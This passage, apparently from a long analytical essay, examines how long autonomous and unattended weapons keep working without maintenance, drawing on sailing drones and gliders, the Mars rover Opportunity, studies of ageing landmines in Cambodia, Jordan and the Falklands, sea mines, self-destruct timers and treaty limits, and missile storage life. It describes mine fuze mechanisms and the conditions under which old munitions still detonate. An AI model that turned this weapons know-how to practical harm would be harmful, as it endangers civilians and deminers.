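The tests took place on land, without the salt air and rolling of a ship at sea. Blue Water, an American company that develops autonomous ships, says it has tested its propulsion system for more than 1,000 hours in the ocean (Marine Link, *Blue Water Surpasses 1000 Hours of Ocean-Based Testing*, 2026). The company compares this with the Navy's 720 hours, but the 1,000-hour total is weaker evidence than one unbroken run if the vessel returned to port between trips and someone inspected the engine.

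### When automation replaced sailors before

GAO's *Uncrewed Maritime Systems* (2022) gives a reason to doubt the Navy's expectations for uncrewed vessels. The Navy had already tried to run crewed ships with fewer sailors by automating their work, a policy it called optimal manning. The automated systems did not work as intended, maintenance costs rose sharply, and the Navy assigned more sailors to its ships again.

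The comparison isn't exact, because optimal manning took people off ships designed for a crew, whereas Defiant was designed to have none. But the Navy couldn't say what upkeep its new vessels would need. GAO found that the December 2020 plan for 143 uncrewed vessels and vehicles by 2045 left out operating and maintenance costs because the Navy thought the designs too immature to model. GAO's later audit, published in June 2026, dealt mainly with how the Navy organises its programmes. The Maritime Executive's *GAO: U.S. Navy's Unmanned Systems Programs Needed Restructuring* (2026) reports one engineering finding, that the Navy caused delays by fixing the requirements for its large uncrewed ship before developing the technology.

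The Navy has one armed ship that fights with nobody aboard, the former destroyer Paul F. Foster. It fires its weapons by remote control at missiles aimed at it, in tests too dangerous for a crew. The ship has not been in a dry dock since 2012, its drive console has had communication problems, and no other ship has propulsion shafts like it, according to GAO findings quoted by Lynn in *GAO found the Navy's uncrewed self-defense test ship*. Mechanics spent 14 months overhauling it in 2024 and 2025. The Navy has no plan to replace it, as Collins (2026) also notes in *GAO Urges Navy to Improve Operational Testing Processes, Infrastructure for New Vessels*. The ship is nearly 50 years old and was designed for a crew of some 300, so it is poor evidence about new designs, but it does show how much work people still do on a ship between uncrewed tests.

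### Sailing drones and underwater gliders

Much smaller vessels have already stayed at sea for months. The American company Saildrone makes a seven-metre craft with a rigid wing for a sail and solar panels to power its instruments. In 2019 one sailed about 22,000 km around Antarctica in 196 days, through waves that the company said were 15 metres high. The company advertises missions of up to a year, after which the drones come back for servicing.

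Liquid Robotics, another American company, makes a surface drone propelled by waves. In November 2011 it sent four of them from San Francisco across the Pacific, with a stop in Hawaii. Two reached Australia, the first after a little over a year.

Underwater gliders are slower still, at about half a knot. A glider pumps oil in and out of a bladder to make itself slightly heavier or lighter than the water, and its wings turn the sinking and rising into forward motion. The pump runs only at the top and bottom of each dive, so a battery can last for months. In 2009 a glider from Rutgers University crossed the Atlantic in 221 days, a year after the university had lost another on the same route.

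Record voyages are a poor guide to typical ones. In 2014, Mario Brito and his colleagues at Britain's National Oceanography Centre published an analysis of 205 missions by European gliders. A deep-diving glider had about a 50% chance of lasting 90 days without its mission ending early, and a shallow-water glider had a 59% chance of lasting 30 days. If the risk of a mission ending early stayed constant over time, deep-diving gliders would last about 130 days on average, and 6% of them would last a year.

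These figures somewhat understate how long a glider could keep working if nobody could fetch it. Operators ended some missions early because they saw a fault developing and recovered the glider, and a few of those gliders might have carried on for weeks. On the other hand, engineers had checked every glider and fitted a fresh battery before launch. Operators have lost gliders to leaks, passing ships and fishing nets, and sharks have bitten several.

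### Marine growth

Anything that stays in the sea collects slime within days and, in warm water, barnacles within weeks. A glider has so little thrust that a modest number of barnacles can stop it making headway. This growth also covers underwater sensors, while salt and bird droppings cover cameras and solar panels above the surface.

Marine growth also increases the power ships need. Michael Schultz of the US Naval Academy calculated in 2007 that a frigate travelling at 15 knots needs about 21% more power with heavy slime on its hull, and 86% more with heavy barnacles. With the barnacles, it would travel little more than half as far on the same fuel. If they had the same effect on Defiant, which is much smaller, its range would fall from 7,000 nautical miles to about 3,800.

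Antifouling paint can protect a hull for several years, but many paints work by shedding a thin layer as water flows past, so they protect a moving ship best. In its 2020 call, DARPA envisioned vessels that would hold position for days or weeks at a time. Holding position saves fuel and reduces engine wear, but it also lets marine growth build up on the hull, which navies remove by sending divers or docking the ship. Keel coolers remove the need to clean strainers, but barnacles can grow on the outside of their pipes and keep the heat in.

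### Opportunity on Mars

NASA's rover Opportunity landed on Mars in January 2004 for a mission of 90 Martian days, each about 40 minutes longer than a day on Earth. It last sent a signal in June 2018, after more than 5,100 Martian days, when a planet-wide dust storm blocked the sunlight from its solar panels. NASA sent more than a thousand commands to restore contact and gave up in February 2019.

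The Opportunity rover lasted over 50 times longer than its planned 90 Martian days, but 90 days was the period NASA needed to be nearly sure of, not a forecast of when the rover would stop. If the engineers had aimed for a 95% chance of completing the 90 days, and the failure rate was constant, the rover's average life would have to be about 1,750 Martian days. For a 99% chance, it would have to be almost 9,000. NASA had also expected dust to cover the solar panels, but gusts of wind kept cleaning them. Opportunity's twin, Spirit, stopped communicating in 2010, about ten months after it got stuck in soft ground.

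The Mars rover Opportunity's moving parts were lightly used. It drove 45 km in 14 years, with a top speed of 5 cm per second, so its wheels turned for about 250 hours if it drove at full speed. The Termit cargo robot in Ukraine moved for that long in under three months. Gravity on Mars is 38% of Earth's, which by the cube rule for bearings would make the same bearing last about 18 times as long. The air is too dry for rust, and nothing grows there. The main difficulty was the cold, with temperature swings of tens of degrees between day and night that strain joints and solder.

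Opportunity also had extensive technical support from engineers on Earth. When it dug itself into a sand ripple in 2005, they tested wheel movements on a copy of the rover and spent more than five weeks getting it out. Because a heater on its arm would not turn off, they had the rover switch off nearly everything at night to save the battery. After the steering on one front wheel jammed, they worked out how to drive without steering that wheel. The rover could avoid rocks by itself, but it could not have solved any of these problems alone.

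### What an armed machine could copy

DARPA's year at sea applies only to what it calls the seaframe, the ship without its mission systems. In its 2020 call, DARPA also left out the software that plans missions and navigates, and asked bidders to set aside space and power for a payload. A weapon would add its own risk of failure. If Defiant carried an air defence gun that ran continuously with an MTBF of 1,000 hours, the gun would almost certainly fail during the voyage, even if the ship met DARPA's target.

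Missiles suit an unattended ship better than guns because they can sit switched off in sealed canisters until launch. A gun's muzzle and turret bearing are exposed to salt, and every burst shakes its mounting. Both weapons need cameras or radar to find targets, and these can't stay switched off or fully sealed if the ship is keeping watch. The nitrogen that protected Microsoft's servers could protect the ship's computers, but not the outside of a camera lens.

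A sailing drone moving at 2.5 knots can't chase a cargo ship, but with a missile it could wait for one to come within range. In October 2025 Lockheed Martin announced that it would put missiles on Saildrone's larger vessels, which are about 20 metres long. These vessels also have a diesel engine, so they need some of the fuel and servicing that the small drones avoid.

Software would struggle to replace human controllers. DARPA wanted Defiant to have a network of sensors that would detect worn equipment and shift work to healthier machines, and software can do this for faults that its designers foresaw. It is much less likely to find a new way out of a sand ripple, and it cannot remove barnacles.

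Autonomous weapons at sea would also face enemies, which machines on Mars and in the Southern Ocean do not. In September 2022 an Iranian warship pulled two unarmed Saildrones from the Red Sea and returned them the next day, without their cameras according to the US Navy. DARPA asked for a ship that resists tampering and can sprint at 20 knots, but a sailing drone carrying a missile could not outrun a fishing boat. After a general collapse, there would be fewer ships to capture the drone or run it down, but it would also have fewer ships to attack.

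As a rough estimate, if a thousand armed sailing drones dropped out at the same rate as the deep gliders, half would stop within 90 days and about 60 would still be sailing after a year. The last would stop after about two years and eight months. Barnacles would probably make it stop sooner, since they would slow all the remaining drones at once.

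## Landmines and sea mines: ageing and built-in time limits

A landmine does nothing until it explodes, so it avoids the fading battery, worn fittings and barnacle growth that stop a sailing drone.

### A weapon that moves once

Once a soldier arms a landmine, it selects its targets by weight. CISR's *Scoping Study of the Effects of Aging on Landmines phase 2* (2010) gives the triggering load as tens of kilograms for anti-personnel mines and hundreds for anti-tank mines. The two kinds often have similar fuzes, with an extra part in the anti-tank version that raises the load, so whether a mine attacks people or vehicles may depend on little more than a stiffer spring.

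In the American M14, a palm-sized plastic anti-personnel mine, the load presses on a Belleville spring, a domed disc that snaps inside out at a certain pressure and drives a firing pin into the detonator. In the Soviet PMN, a footstep pushes down a plunger and frees a steel striker, which a compressed spring has been pushing against since the mine was armed. The small, sensitive detonator then sets off the main charge, usually TNT.

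The victim's foot or the spring supplies all the energy, and nothing wears because the mechanism only has to work once. A mine is in use for practically none of its life, so only the failure rate at rest matters in the formula for machines that spend most of their time at rest. A mine also has few parts that can fail. CISR rates a mine on seven components (cover, casing, striker, firing pin, spring, cap and main charge), whereas the Rome Laboratory's aircraft receiver had 341.

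Diplomats may not count mines as autonomous weapons. The GGE on LAWS draft can cover a weapon whose target parameters a person set beforehand, as a mine's designer does, but it also requires the weapon to identify its target, which a pressure plate hardly does. A sea mine that compares a ship's sound with a stored recording fits the draft much better. The draft also allows certain types of weapon to be excluded later, and mines are an obvious candidate.

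### Thirty years in the ground

Colin King, a former British Army bomb disposal officer who dismantles live munitions for a living, pointed out in *As Mines Grow Old* (2008) that many mines are made of steel or wood, and that most plastics also degrade under some conditions. In the early 1990s, the press and some technical experts had described plastic mines as lasting indefinitely. King thought this was wrong and that hardly anyone had checked.

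Between 2008 and 2010, King's consultancy and the Center for International Stabilization and Recovery (CISR), at James Madison University in Virginia, carried out the first substantial study of how landmines age. They worked in hot, wet Cambodia and hot, dry Jordan. Deminers located each mine, and the team uncovered and photographed it, bagged the surrounding soil and removed the mine with its detonator. In workshops, the team dismantled 16 mines from Cambodia and 15 from Jordan, checked whether the moving parts still moved and fired some of the detonators. Chemists and geologists in Virginia then identified the plastics and examined sectioned firing pins under an electron microscope. King added mines he had examined in the Falkland Islands. Most of the mines had been in the ground for about 30 years.

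Water did most of the damage. The casing kept the inside dry for years, but once it leaked, the parts decayed much faster. Roots and knocks had opened many of the Cambodian mines, and brush fires had damaged seals in Jordan. When the toughest plastic mines from the Falklands leaked, it was usually because a soldier had not screwed the detonator plug in tightly enough.

The Cambodian PMNs are an example of the second stage. Water gets past the rusting steel band that holds the rubber cover on. The striker spring is iron with a thin coating of tin, and when the coating fails, the iron rusts until the spring breaks and can no longer drive the striker. Some of the PMNs had reached this point, while others still seemed able to work. PMNs of similar age in Afghanistan, which is much drier, were mostly in better condition.

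The explosive usually lasted longer than the mechanism. The team fired two PMN detonators with a fuze in good condition, and both went off. The PMD-6, a Russian mine in a wooden box, was in far worse condition. The box's lid has to push out a pin to fire the mine, but every box had rotted away, so none of these mines could work as designed. However, when the team set fire to two of the TNT blocks with the remains of the detonators still inside, both eventually exploded. In the terms used earlier, the PMD-6 remained a residual hazard after its operating life had ended.

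By contrast, the British Mk 5 anti-tank mines in Jordan, which dated from the Second World War, had working fuzes, but their explosive had melted, recrystallised and swollen until it forced off the base plate. The team doubted that the explosive would detonate completely.

CISR concluded that most mines were becoming non-functional, which doesn't mean that most had already failed. Most of the mines from Jordan and the Falklands could apparently still work. The study couldn't reliably show how many had failed, because the team had only a handful of each type and, where it had a choice, deliberately picked mines that ranged from the best preserved to the worst.

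The part of a mine that detects the target can fail before the mechanism does. Most tripwire is soft iron or mild steel, and King wrote that it would rust away within a few years in hot, wet countries. By then, the HALO Trust, a mine-clearance charity, had not seen a working tripwire in Cambodia for some time. Mines that stand on wooden stakes fall over when the stakes rot. The Italian TS-50, a plastic mine known for its durable casing, contains a small inflatable bladder that breaks down in hot weather, and the mine doesn't work without it.

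Nearly all of these changes make a mine less likely to explode. But after the 1991 Gulf War, clearance workers reported that some Czech PT Mi-Ba-III anti-tank mines were going off by themselves because the plastic part that held back the striker had turned brittle. Some people died. CISR also thought a few mines might stop working when damp and start again when they dried out.

### Thirty-seven years in the Falklands

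CISR tried to turn its findings into a forecast. It scored each of a mine's seven components from 1 for the most durable materials to 5 for the least, and added up the scores. The American M19, with a casing that resists almost everything and a stainless steel firing pin, got 8. The PMN got 19 and the wooden PMD-6 got 27. Among the mines in the Falklands, the Italian SB-81 scored 12, while the Italian SB-33 and the Spanish P4B both scored 14. (One of CISR's tables gives the SB-81 as 14, but its component scores add up to 12.)

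The index ranks mines by how soon they should fail, but it doesn't estimate the number of years. King had a chance to test it in March 2019, near the end of an eleven-year programme to clear the mines that Argentine forces had laid in the Falkland Islands in 1982. He examined mines from the coast in a workshop outside Stanley, the capital. Earlier work, mostly on plastic mines from inland, had suggested that all the islands' mines might be close to the end of their operating lives.

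King (2021), in *The Exploitation of Landmines in the Falkland Islands*, examined the casing, fuze and explosives of each type of mine. He paid most attention to the detonators, because a mine can't work as designed if its detonator is dead. He built a rig from the fuze of a recovered mine, which let him release a spring-loaded striker onto a detonator from behind the container while a camera recorded the result. The table gives his findings.

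| Mine | Condition in 2019 | Able to work as designed? |
|---|---|---|
| FMK-1, Argentine anti-personnel | Casing, fuze and explosives well preserved | Yes, possibly for many more years |
| M1, Argentine anti-tank | Heavy rust outside, but fuze and explosives well preserved | Yes, in some cases |
| SB-33, Italian anti-personnel | Detonators almost as new | Yes, possibly for many more years |
| No. 6, Israeli anti-tank | Fuze seized, some detonators possibly live | Only under heavy pressure or shock |
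| No. 4, Israeli anti-personnel | Fuze seized, some detonators live | No, but something else could set it off |
| P4B, Spanish anti-personnel | Casing broken, striker spring rusted, detonators probably dead | Unlikely |
| SB-81, Italian anti-tank | Striker spring rusted away, detonators probably dead | Unlikely |

The SB-81 and P4B had each failed in both the fuze and the explosive train, and King was more confident that these mines no longer worked than that mines with a single fault did not. A single fault may not be enough to disable a mine, and CISR had noted that the P4B might work even after its spring had rusted away.

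The forecast predicted that the SB-81 would outlast the SB-33, but the SB-81 failed first. The SB-33 also did better than the P4B, although they had the same score. King thought the coastal SB-33s might have done even better than those from inland because somebody had pushed their detonator plugs in more tightly. The index scores only materials, as CISR acknowledged, so it can't account for how carefully people fitted the plugs in 1982.

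King himself had made a similar mistake in 2008, when he called it "almost inconceivable" that the steel-cased anti-tank mines on a Falklands beach still worked, given the salt water, sand and weather. The M1s he tested in 2019 had come out of coastal sand and were so rusty that some were barely recognisable. But their heavy brass fuze bodies had kept the fuzes dry, and his tests left no doubt that some of the mines could still destroy a vehicle. Most of the SB-81s looked almost factory-fresh. CISR had reported that a mine's appearance was generally a fair guide to whether it worked, but the opposite was true of these two types.

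King reported results by type but not how many mines of each type he tested, so we can't calculate a failure rate. His results are still strong evidence that a mine can keep working for at least 37 years without maintenance in a cold, wet, salty place. Some of the Second World War mines in Jordan still worked after more than 60 years.

### How long the last mines last

For its planning charts, CISR assumed that the lifetimes of mines of one type follow a bell curve, with most failing near the average age and a few much earlier or later. With an illustrative average of 40 years and a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 10 years, about 230 of 10,000 mines would still work after 60 years and about 13 after 70. If the mines failed at a constant rate with the same average lifetime, more than 2,000 would still work after 60 years, so ageing eventually leaves far fewer working mines.

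The Falklands results suggest that a single bell curve underestimates how many mines last a long time. If mines fail because water gets in, leaky mines age much faster than dry ones. Suppose half of the 10,000 mines leak and last 20 years on average, while the others last 60, with the same spread as before in each group. The overall average is still 40 years, but 2,500 mines would work after 60 years and about 800 after 70.

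The engineers who studied the Apache probably mistook the effect of mixing short-lived and long-lived parts for a gain in durability. In a minefield, the apparent gain may be partly real, because the mines that survive the early decades are disproportionately the dry ones. Finding that most of a field's mines are dead therefore doesn't mean the rest will soon fail.

In 2008, King suggested that authorities might fence off some low-priority minefields and leave the mines for years to become harmless. His later results make that harder to recommend unless someone first digs up a good sample of the mines and tests the detonators.

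### Mines in the sea

There is far less evidence on munitions under water, mostly because navies leave them alone or blow them up where they lie. *Studying the Effects of Aging on Ammunition Under Water* (Neitzey and King, 2024), a summary of research for the US Department of Defense, therefore relies largely on evidence from land. Munitions tend to fail in the sea, but marine life can build a crust over them that slows corrosion. In Denmark, clearance teams found that Second World War mines exposed to salt water had stopped working long before anyone removed them, because the salt water had altered the explosive in the detonators and corroded the fuzes.

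The classic naval contact mine, a floating sphere on a cable, is nearly as self-sufficient as a landmine. Each of its soft lead horns contains a glass tube of liquid. When a ship bends a horn, the glass breaks and the liquid runs into a dry battery cell, producing the current that fires the mine. The cell stays dry until then, so it can't run down. The mine's operating life usually ends when marine growth weighs it down until ships pass above it, or when the cable corrodes and the mine drifts away.

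Influence mines lie on the seabed and respond to a ship's magnetic field, noise or pressure. Their sensors must run continuously on a battery, which lasts for months or at most a few years. The US Navy's CAPTOR, introduced in the late 1970s, is the closest to the modern idea of an autonomous weapon. It listened for submarines, distinguished them from surface ships and launched a homing torpedo at them, but it could keep working for only months.

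Wartime mines sank ships for several years after 1945. The Danish passenger ship Kjøbenhavn hit one in June 1948 and sank, killing 48 people. The original fuzes now pose very little danger to ships, but the charges can still explode. In August 2019 the German navy blew up 42 British ground mines from the Second World War in the Fehmarn Belt, between Germany and Denmark. Because the navy set them off with its own charges, the explosions are good evidence of how well the main explosive keeps in cold water, but not of whether the fuzes still worked.

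Neitzey and King stress that a munition which can no longer work as designed may still be dangerous. If the fuze has failed, it generally takes more energy to set off the charge, but a trawl, a dredger or a fire might supply it. They also say that a munition which washes ashore might become dangerous again as it dries out. The only types to have washed up on the Falklands, the SB-81 and C3B anti-tank mines, had failed at two points, so King was fairly confident that any more of them would be duds.

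Under the Eighth Hague Convention of 1907, a drifting contact mine must become harmless within an hour of leaving the control of whoever laid it, and a moored one must become harmless as soon as it breaks loose. Designers can make a moored mine do this with a switch that the pull of the cable holds closed, so that a slack cable cuts the firing circuit. But the switch is a mechanical part in salt water, and it may have to work years after anyone last inspected it.

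Drifting mines reappeared in the Black Sea in 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and the two countries blamed each other. Turkish divers dealt with one near the Bosphorus in March. In September, the crew of the Romanian minesweeper Dmitrie Nicolescu was trying to dispose of another when it exploded against the ship and holed its hull. Whatever was supposed to make that mine harmless had not worked.

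### Timers and batteries that run down

Designers can limit a mine's life in two ways. Self-destruction blows the mine up after a set time. Self-deactivation leaves it inert when a part it needs, generally the battery, runs out permanently. American mines scattered by aircraft and artillery use both. Launch switches on a battery that powers the sensor and a timer, which the crew can typically set to four hours, 48 hours or 15 days. If the timer fails, the mine can no longer fire once the battery dies.

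Because the timer and the mine run off one battery, a dead battery that stops the timer also stops the mine from working. This is a rare case in which a common cause of failure helps, but it only limits the mine's operating life, and the explosive stays in the ground with the detonator next to it.

The mines protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, as amended in 1996, sets the legal standard for anti-personnel mines delivered from a distance, for example by aircraft or artillery. No more than 10% of the activated mines may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days. Each must also have a back-up self-deactivation feature, so that no more than one in 1,000 still works as a mine after 120 days.

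For 10,000 mines, the standard permits up to 1,000 to remain unexploded after a month and up to ten to still work after four months. If the timer misses 1,000, the back-up has to disable at least 990 of them. Disabled mines still contain explosive, so a country could comply in full and leave 1,000 explosive mines in the ground. The protocol requires these features in remotely delivered anti-tank mines only as far as feasible, and it doesn't cover anti-ship mines.

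The protocol requires the exhaustion of the part to be irreversible, but a battery that is too cold to fire a mine in January may recover in April. Cold also slows the reactions that drain an idle battery, so a mine may stay live longer in a Finnish winter than in the desert where it was tested.

### Tests and battlefields

The Pentagon has long claimed that these mechanisms are extremely reliable. In 2020 an official said an American mine had a six in a million chance of remaining active after its set time.

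Earlier claims of this sort can be checked against evidence from the 1991 Gulf War. GAO reported in 2002 that American forces had scattered about 118,000 self-destructing mines. The Defense Department's stated failure rate of about one in 10,000 would have left about 12 of them unexploded. But a contractor that cleared one of Kuwait's seven sectors after the war reported finding nearly 2,000. That is at least 1.7% of all the mines used, about 170 times the expected number.

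Many of the 2,000 mines had probably never armed themselves, and the batteries in the others would have run out, so they were unlikely to explode if someone stepped on them. The 1.7% figure is also well within the protocol's 10% limit. But it shows how far tests can understate what is left on a battlefield, and the true figure may be higher because the contractor's total excludes mines in the other six sectors.

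King had helped to show the same thing for the M85, an Israeli bomblet that should destroy itself within seconds of landing if it doesn't explode on impact. Tests had put the failure rate at around 1% or less. After the 2006 war in Lebanon, King and Norwegian researchers estimated from remains on the ground that about 10% had failed. Testers usually drop new munitions on hard, level ground, while in war old ones land in mud, trees and ploughed fields. If the self-destruct mechanism doesn't arm properly on landing, it can't destroy the munition later.

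Timers appear to have worked better in the best-known case at sea. In 1972 the United States laid mines with timers in the approaches to Haiphong and other North Vietnamese ports. When American helicopters and ships swept the waters in 1973, under the peace agreement, they set off only one mine. The rest had presumably destroyed themselves or gone inert, although a sweep can't distinguish an inert mine from a live one that failed to respond.

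A time limit set by a battery running down needs no outside input and takes effect whatever the software does. A drone that lands when it loses its radio link, by contrast, has to detect the loss and respond correctly. Because the limit depends on the battery running out for good, it is hard to apply to a machine that can recharge. The designers of a robot with solar panels would have to add a separate part that runs out permanently, or rely on a clock.

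### Mines without timers come back

The amended protocol still lets armies lay anti-personnel mines by hand with no timer or self-deactivation if they fence and mark the area and soldiers monitor it to keep civilians out. An army is excused from these duties if it loses the ground to an enemy attack and can no longer carry them out. The permission therefore depends on people guarding the area for as long as the mines last, which on King's evidence may be longer than the careers of the soldiers who laid them.

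A stricter treaty, the Ottawa Convention of 1997, bans anti-personnel mines altogether, with or without timers. Five countries on or near Russia's border have left it. The withdrawals of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania took effect in December 2025, Finland's in January 2026 and Poland's in February. All five still belong to the amended protocol, so they can lay long-lived mines by hand only inside fenced, guarded areas, and any mines they scatter from a distance need timers. They may not choose long-lived mines, but a country that wants a barrier to last for years has a practical reason to, because a mine that stops working within 120 days has to be replaced three times a year.

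The United States never joined the Ottawa Convention. When it agreed in November 2024 to send anti-personnel mines to Ukraine, officials said the mines run on batteries and become inert within four hours to two weeks.

### Time limits for other autonomous weapons

Limits on how long other autonomous weapons may operate have been part of the Geneva talks for several years. The expert group said in its 2023 report that states should limit the duration and scope of operations, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. Article 36 (2025), a British group that campaigns on weapons law, noted that the draft governments were to discuss that March included a limit on duration, and urged them to keep it.

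By December 2025, the draft had two passages on the subject. In the first, states should make sure that people can anticipate and control a weapon's effects, partly by limiting the types of target, the area, the number of attacks and the duration. The other passage deals with the end of the weapon's life. States should ensure that people can deactivate weapons in a timely manner "and/or" that the weapons contain a mechanism for self-destruction, self-deactivation or self-neutralisation. (Self-neutralisation makes a weapon inoperable without necessarily using up or destroying any part of it.)

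The "and/or" matters for an abandoned weapon because a sentry gun that its operators can switch off by radio meets the wording even if it can't shut itself down. If the operators die or flee, nobody sends the signal. With "and" alone, the gun would also need something like a mine's dying battery. The draft also has no equivalent of 30 days, 120 days or one in 1,000, so a ten-year limit would technically comply. The verb is only "should", but the draft separately prohibits outright any use of autonomous weapons whose effects the user can't anticipate and limit as the law of war requires. A lawyer could argue that a gun left running with nobody to stop it breaks that rule.

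Governments kept revising the text. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists a new version from June 2026, followed by two drafts of the final report, the second dated 3 September, the day before the talks ended. The December wording therefore shows what governments were considering, which may not be what they settled on.

The review conference in November 2026 had to decide what to do with the result. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had proposed negotiating a binding treaty. About 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Reuters reporting relayed by Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The convention works by consensus, so a single objection can block a decision.

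Under the compromise, the experts who develop the instrument over the next two years will also recommend whether it should be binding, A News reported. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said that a binding agreement was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted that the conference had not agreed to a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate one. Until at least 2028, then, only the treaty rules for mines will set a numerical limit on how long a weapon may stay dangerous by itself. The oldest of these limits, set in 1907, is also the shortest, at one hour.

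## Stored missiles, standby guns and ageing electronics

A guided missile has to do much more than a landmine to work after years of neglect. Within a second or two it must start a battery, light a motor, read its seeker and move its fins. Missiles still last well in storage, mostly because nearly everything in them stays switched off until launch.

### How a missile ages in its box

Many smaller rocket motors burn a mixture of nitrocellulose and nitroglycerine. Both break down slowly at room temperature and release nitrogen oxides, which speed up the breakdown. Manufacturers add a stabiliser that absorbs these gases. After it runs out, the propellant decays faster and faster, and a large, hot pile of it can catch fire by itself. Armies therefore test samples and destroy any batch that is low on stabiliser. If nobody is left to do this, some depots will eventually blow up, destroying other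 weapons stored in them.

Larger motors mostly use propellant made of ammonium perchlorate and aluminium powder in synthetic rubber. Oxygen hardens the rubber, and temperature changes can pull it away from the casing. A crack exposes more propellant to the flame, so the pressure rises and the motor may burst. A missile with a cracked motor can look undamaged and pass every electrical test.

Heat speeds all this up. As a common rule of thumb, chemical ageing doubles in speed for every 10 °C rise in temperature, so a propellant that lasts 20 years at 20 °C would last about five at 40 °C.

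Water damages missiles as much as it damages mines. Many missiles are stored in sealed tubes with rubber O-rings and a cartridge of desiccant. When an O-ring hardens and lets in damp air, the desiccant absorbs moisture until it is full, and then the metal starts to corrode. The gold plating on connector pins is very thin and has tiny pores, so the metal underneath can corrode and the corrosion can spread over the contact. Steel hardly rusts if the relative humidity stays below about 50%, so depots run dehumidifiers, which stop working when the power fails.

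The Stinger, an American shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missile, gives a good indication of which parts deteriorate with age. To extend the life of old Stingers by ten years, the US Army had workers replace the flight motor, warhead section, gas generator, O-rings and desiccant, according to the aviation news site Alert 5. The replacement of the warhead section is weak evidence of ageing, because the new one also had a better fuze.

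In 2022 Germany promised Ukraine 2,700 Soviet-designed Strela missiles, similar to the Stinger, from old East German stocks that had been stored for thirty-odd years without such work. German press reports said about 700 were unusable and described fine cracks in the motors. That would leave about three quarters that passed inspection, though passing doesn't prove that a missile would hit an aircraft.

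### Batteries that stay inert until launch

A missile carries a reserve battery because a rechargeable one would age in storage, as the drone batteries described earlier do. A reserve battery produces almost no current until something activates it. The horn of an old naval mine works the same way.

Thermal batteries are the most common type in missiles. Their electrolyte, which carries electric charge between the electrodes, is a salt that is solid at room temperature and barely conducts until a small pyrotechnic charge melts it at launch. According to Sandia National Laboratories' *New thermal battery manufacturing method to be industrialized*, these batteries can remain inert for years before activation.

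*Storage Reliability of Missile Materiel Program, Missile Systems Battery Analysis* (Mitchell, 1978) describes a missile battery that weighs 340 g, reaches full power within half a second and then delivers about 90 W for 11 seconds. Its total output is 0.28 Wh, less than 1% of what a lithium battery of the same weight holds. It needs about two joules from the launcher's battery to start, so a working missile won't fire if the launcher's battery is dead.

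The same report has unusually good data on how these batteries hold up in storage. Technicians took 200 thermal batteries out of storage and fired them, many after cooling them to −40 °C or heating them to 54 °C. The batteries had spent a combined 10.6 million hours in storage, and one failed. That is about 94 failures per billion hours, which at a constant rate would mean that 1.6% fail within 20 years. With only one failure the true rate is uncertain, and at the report's upper limit about 6% would fail in that time.

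These batteries had been in storage for six years on average, and the oldest for about ten, so the 20-year figures assume that nothing new goes wrong in the second decade. Silver-zinc batteries, another type, keep their liquid electrolyte in a separate tank and squirt it into the cells at launch. None of the 993 in Mitchell's data failed, but they had been in storage for only 2.7 years on average.

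Thermal batteries may slowly discharge before they are activated, and they often spend decades connected to a circuit, according to *Discharge in Unactivated Thermal Batteries*, by Wesolowski, Perdue and colleagues at Sandia. The solid salt leaks so little current that almost any circuit drains the battery more than its own leakage does, so estimates of shelf life have to include the circuit's drain.

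A drone that must be stored for decades could use a reserve battery, but it would not fly far. The silver-zinc missile battery in Mitchell's example stores about 42 Wh per kilogram, roughly a quarter of what a rechargeable lithium pack does, so a quadcopter that normally flies for half an hour would get a single flight of seven or eight minutes. Non-rechargeable lithium cells are a better choice because they can be stored for ten years or more and hold more energy than rechargeable ones, although the types that hold the most are poor at delivering the bursts of current a quadcopter needs.

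### What a shelf life certifies

Shelf life is the storage period for which a manufacturer or armed force certifies a munition, based on evidence that it will work reliably enough for that long. It is usually much shorter than the time most of the munitions would take to fail.

Suppose that missiles of one type last 40 years on average and their failures follow a Weibull distribution with β = 4. If the army requires at least 90% to work, it can certify them for 25 years. About half would still work at 40 years, and about 3% at 60. The certified life alone doesn't predict these later figures, because setting it only requires estimating when the working share falls to 90%.

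Armies learn how reliable old missiles are by using some up in tests. The U.S. Army's *Army researchers extend missile system shelf life* (2015) describes how its engineers take a sample of missiles every year and test all the components for deterioration. They also fire missiles from the stockpile, inspect others without damaging them, and collect reports on every missile that troops fire. If 29 missiles in a row work, the testers can be 95% confident that at least 90% of the stock works. If one fails, they need 45 successes out of 46 to be equally confident. Testing is expensive, so the Army shares the work with the Navy, the Air Force and foreign buyers of the same missiles.

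By 2015 this testing had raised the average shelf life of the Army's missile systems from 7.9 years to 22.6. Megan Shumate, an engineer on the programme, said it had doubled the life of most systems, so a few must have gained much more. Raytheon, which makes the Patriot air defence missile, announced in 2017 that tests had supported extending the life of one version from 30 years to 45. Mitchell gives an early example of equipment outlasting its rated life. A typical specification for a silver-zinc battery gave a shelf life of up to five years, but manufacturers and users told his team that more than 14 years in service was not uncommon.

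Workers may also repair a missile to extend its service life. In 2014 the Army began a project of nearly $11 million, or about $5,500 per missile, to replace ageing parts in 2,005 Stingers, according to the U.S. Army's *Stinger upgrade to increase service life, capabilities* (2014). After Russia invaded Ukraine, the Army paid for an inspection of about 2,700 more that it had written off because of their age, MilitaryLeak's *US Army to Revive FIM-92 Stinger Man-Portable Air Defense System (MANPADS) Inventory* (2024) reports. Workers at an ammunition plant in Oklahoma tested launch tubes for leaks and returned nearly 1,900 missiles to the inventory, according to the U.S. Army. If all of those came from the 2,700, about 70% of that group returned to the inventory.

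Only extensions based on testing, without replacing parts, are evidence of how long an abandoned missile would last. A missile that passes its tests at 22 years would have been in the same condition at that age in a locked bunker at the same temperature. A refurbished Stinger has a new motor, which nobody would have fitted after a collapse.

Some Stingers did lose their maintainers. The United States gave Afghan fighters more than 2,000 of them in the 1980s, and the CIA later tried to buy back the ones left over. The missiles were over a decade old when American aircraft returned in 2001, and nobody has confirmed that one of them hit an American aircraft. Dead batteries may be the reason, but the Taliban also had few missiles left, and most of the aircraft flew too high for the missiles to reach.

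### Minuteman III

The Minuteman III, an American nuclear missile, is a possible counterexample to the view that complex weapons are fragile. It entered service in 1970 with a planned life of ten years. If it stays until about 2050, it will have served for at least 75 years, according to Military Times' *US Air Force may keep Minuteman III nukes operating until 2050* (2025).

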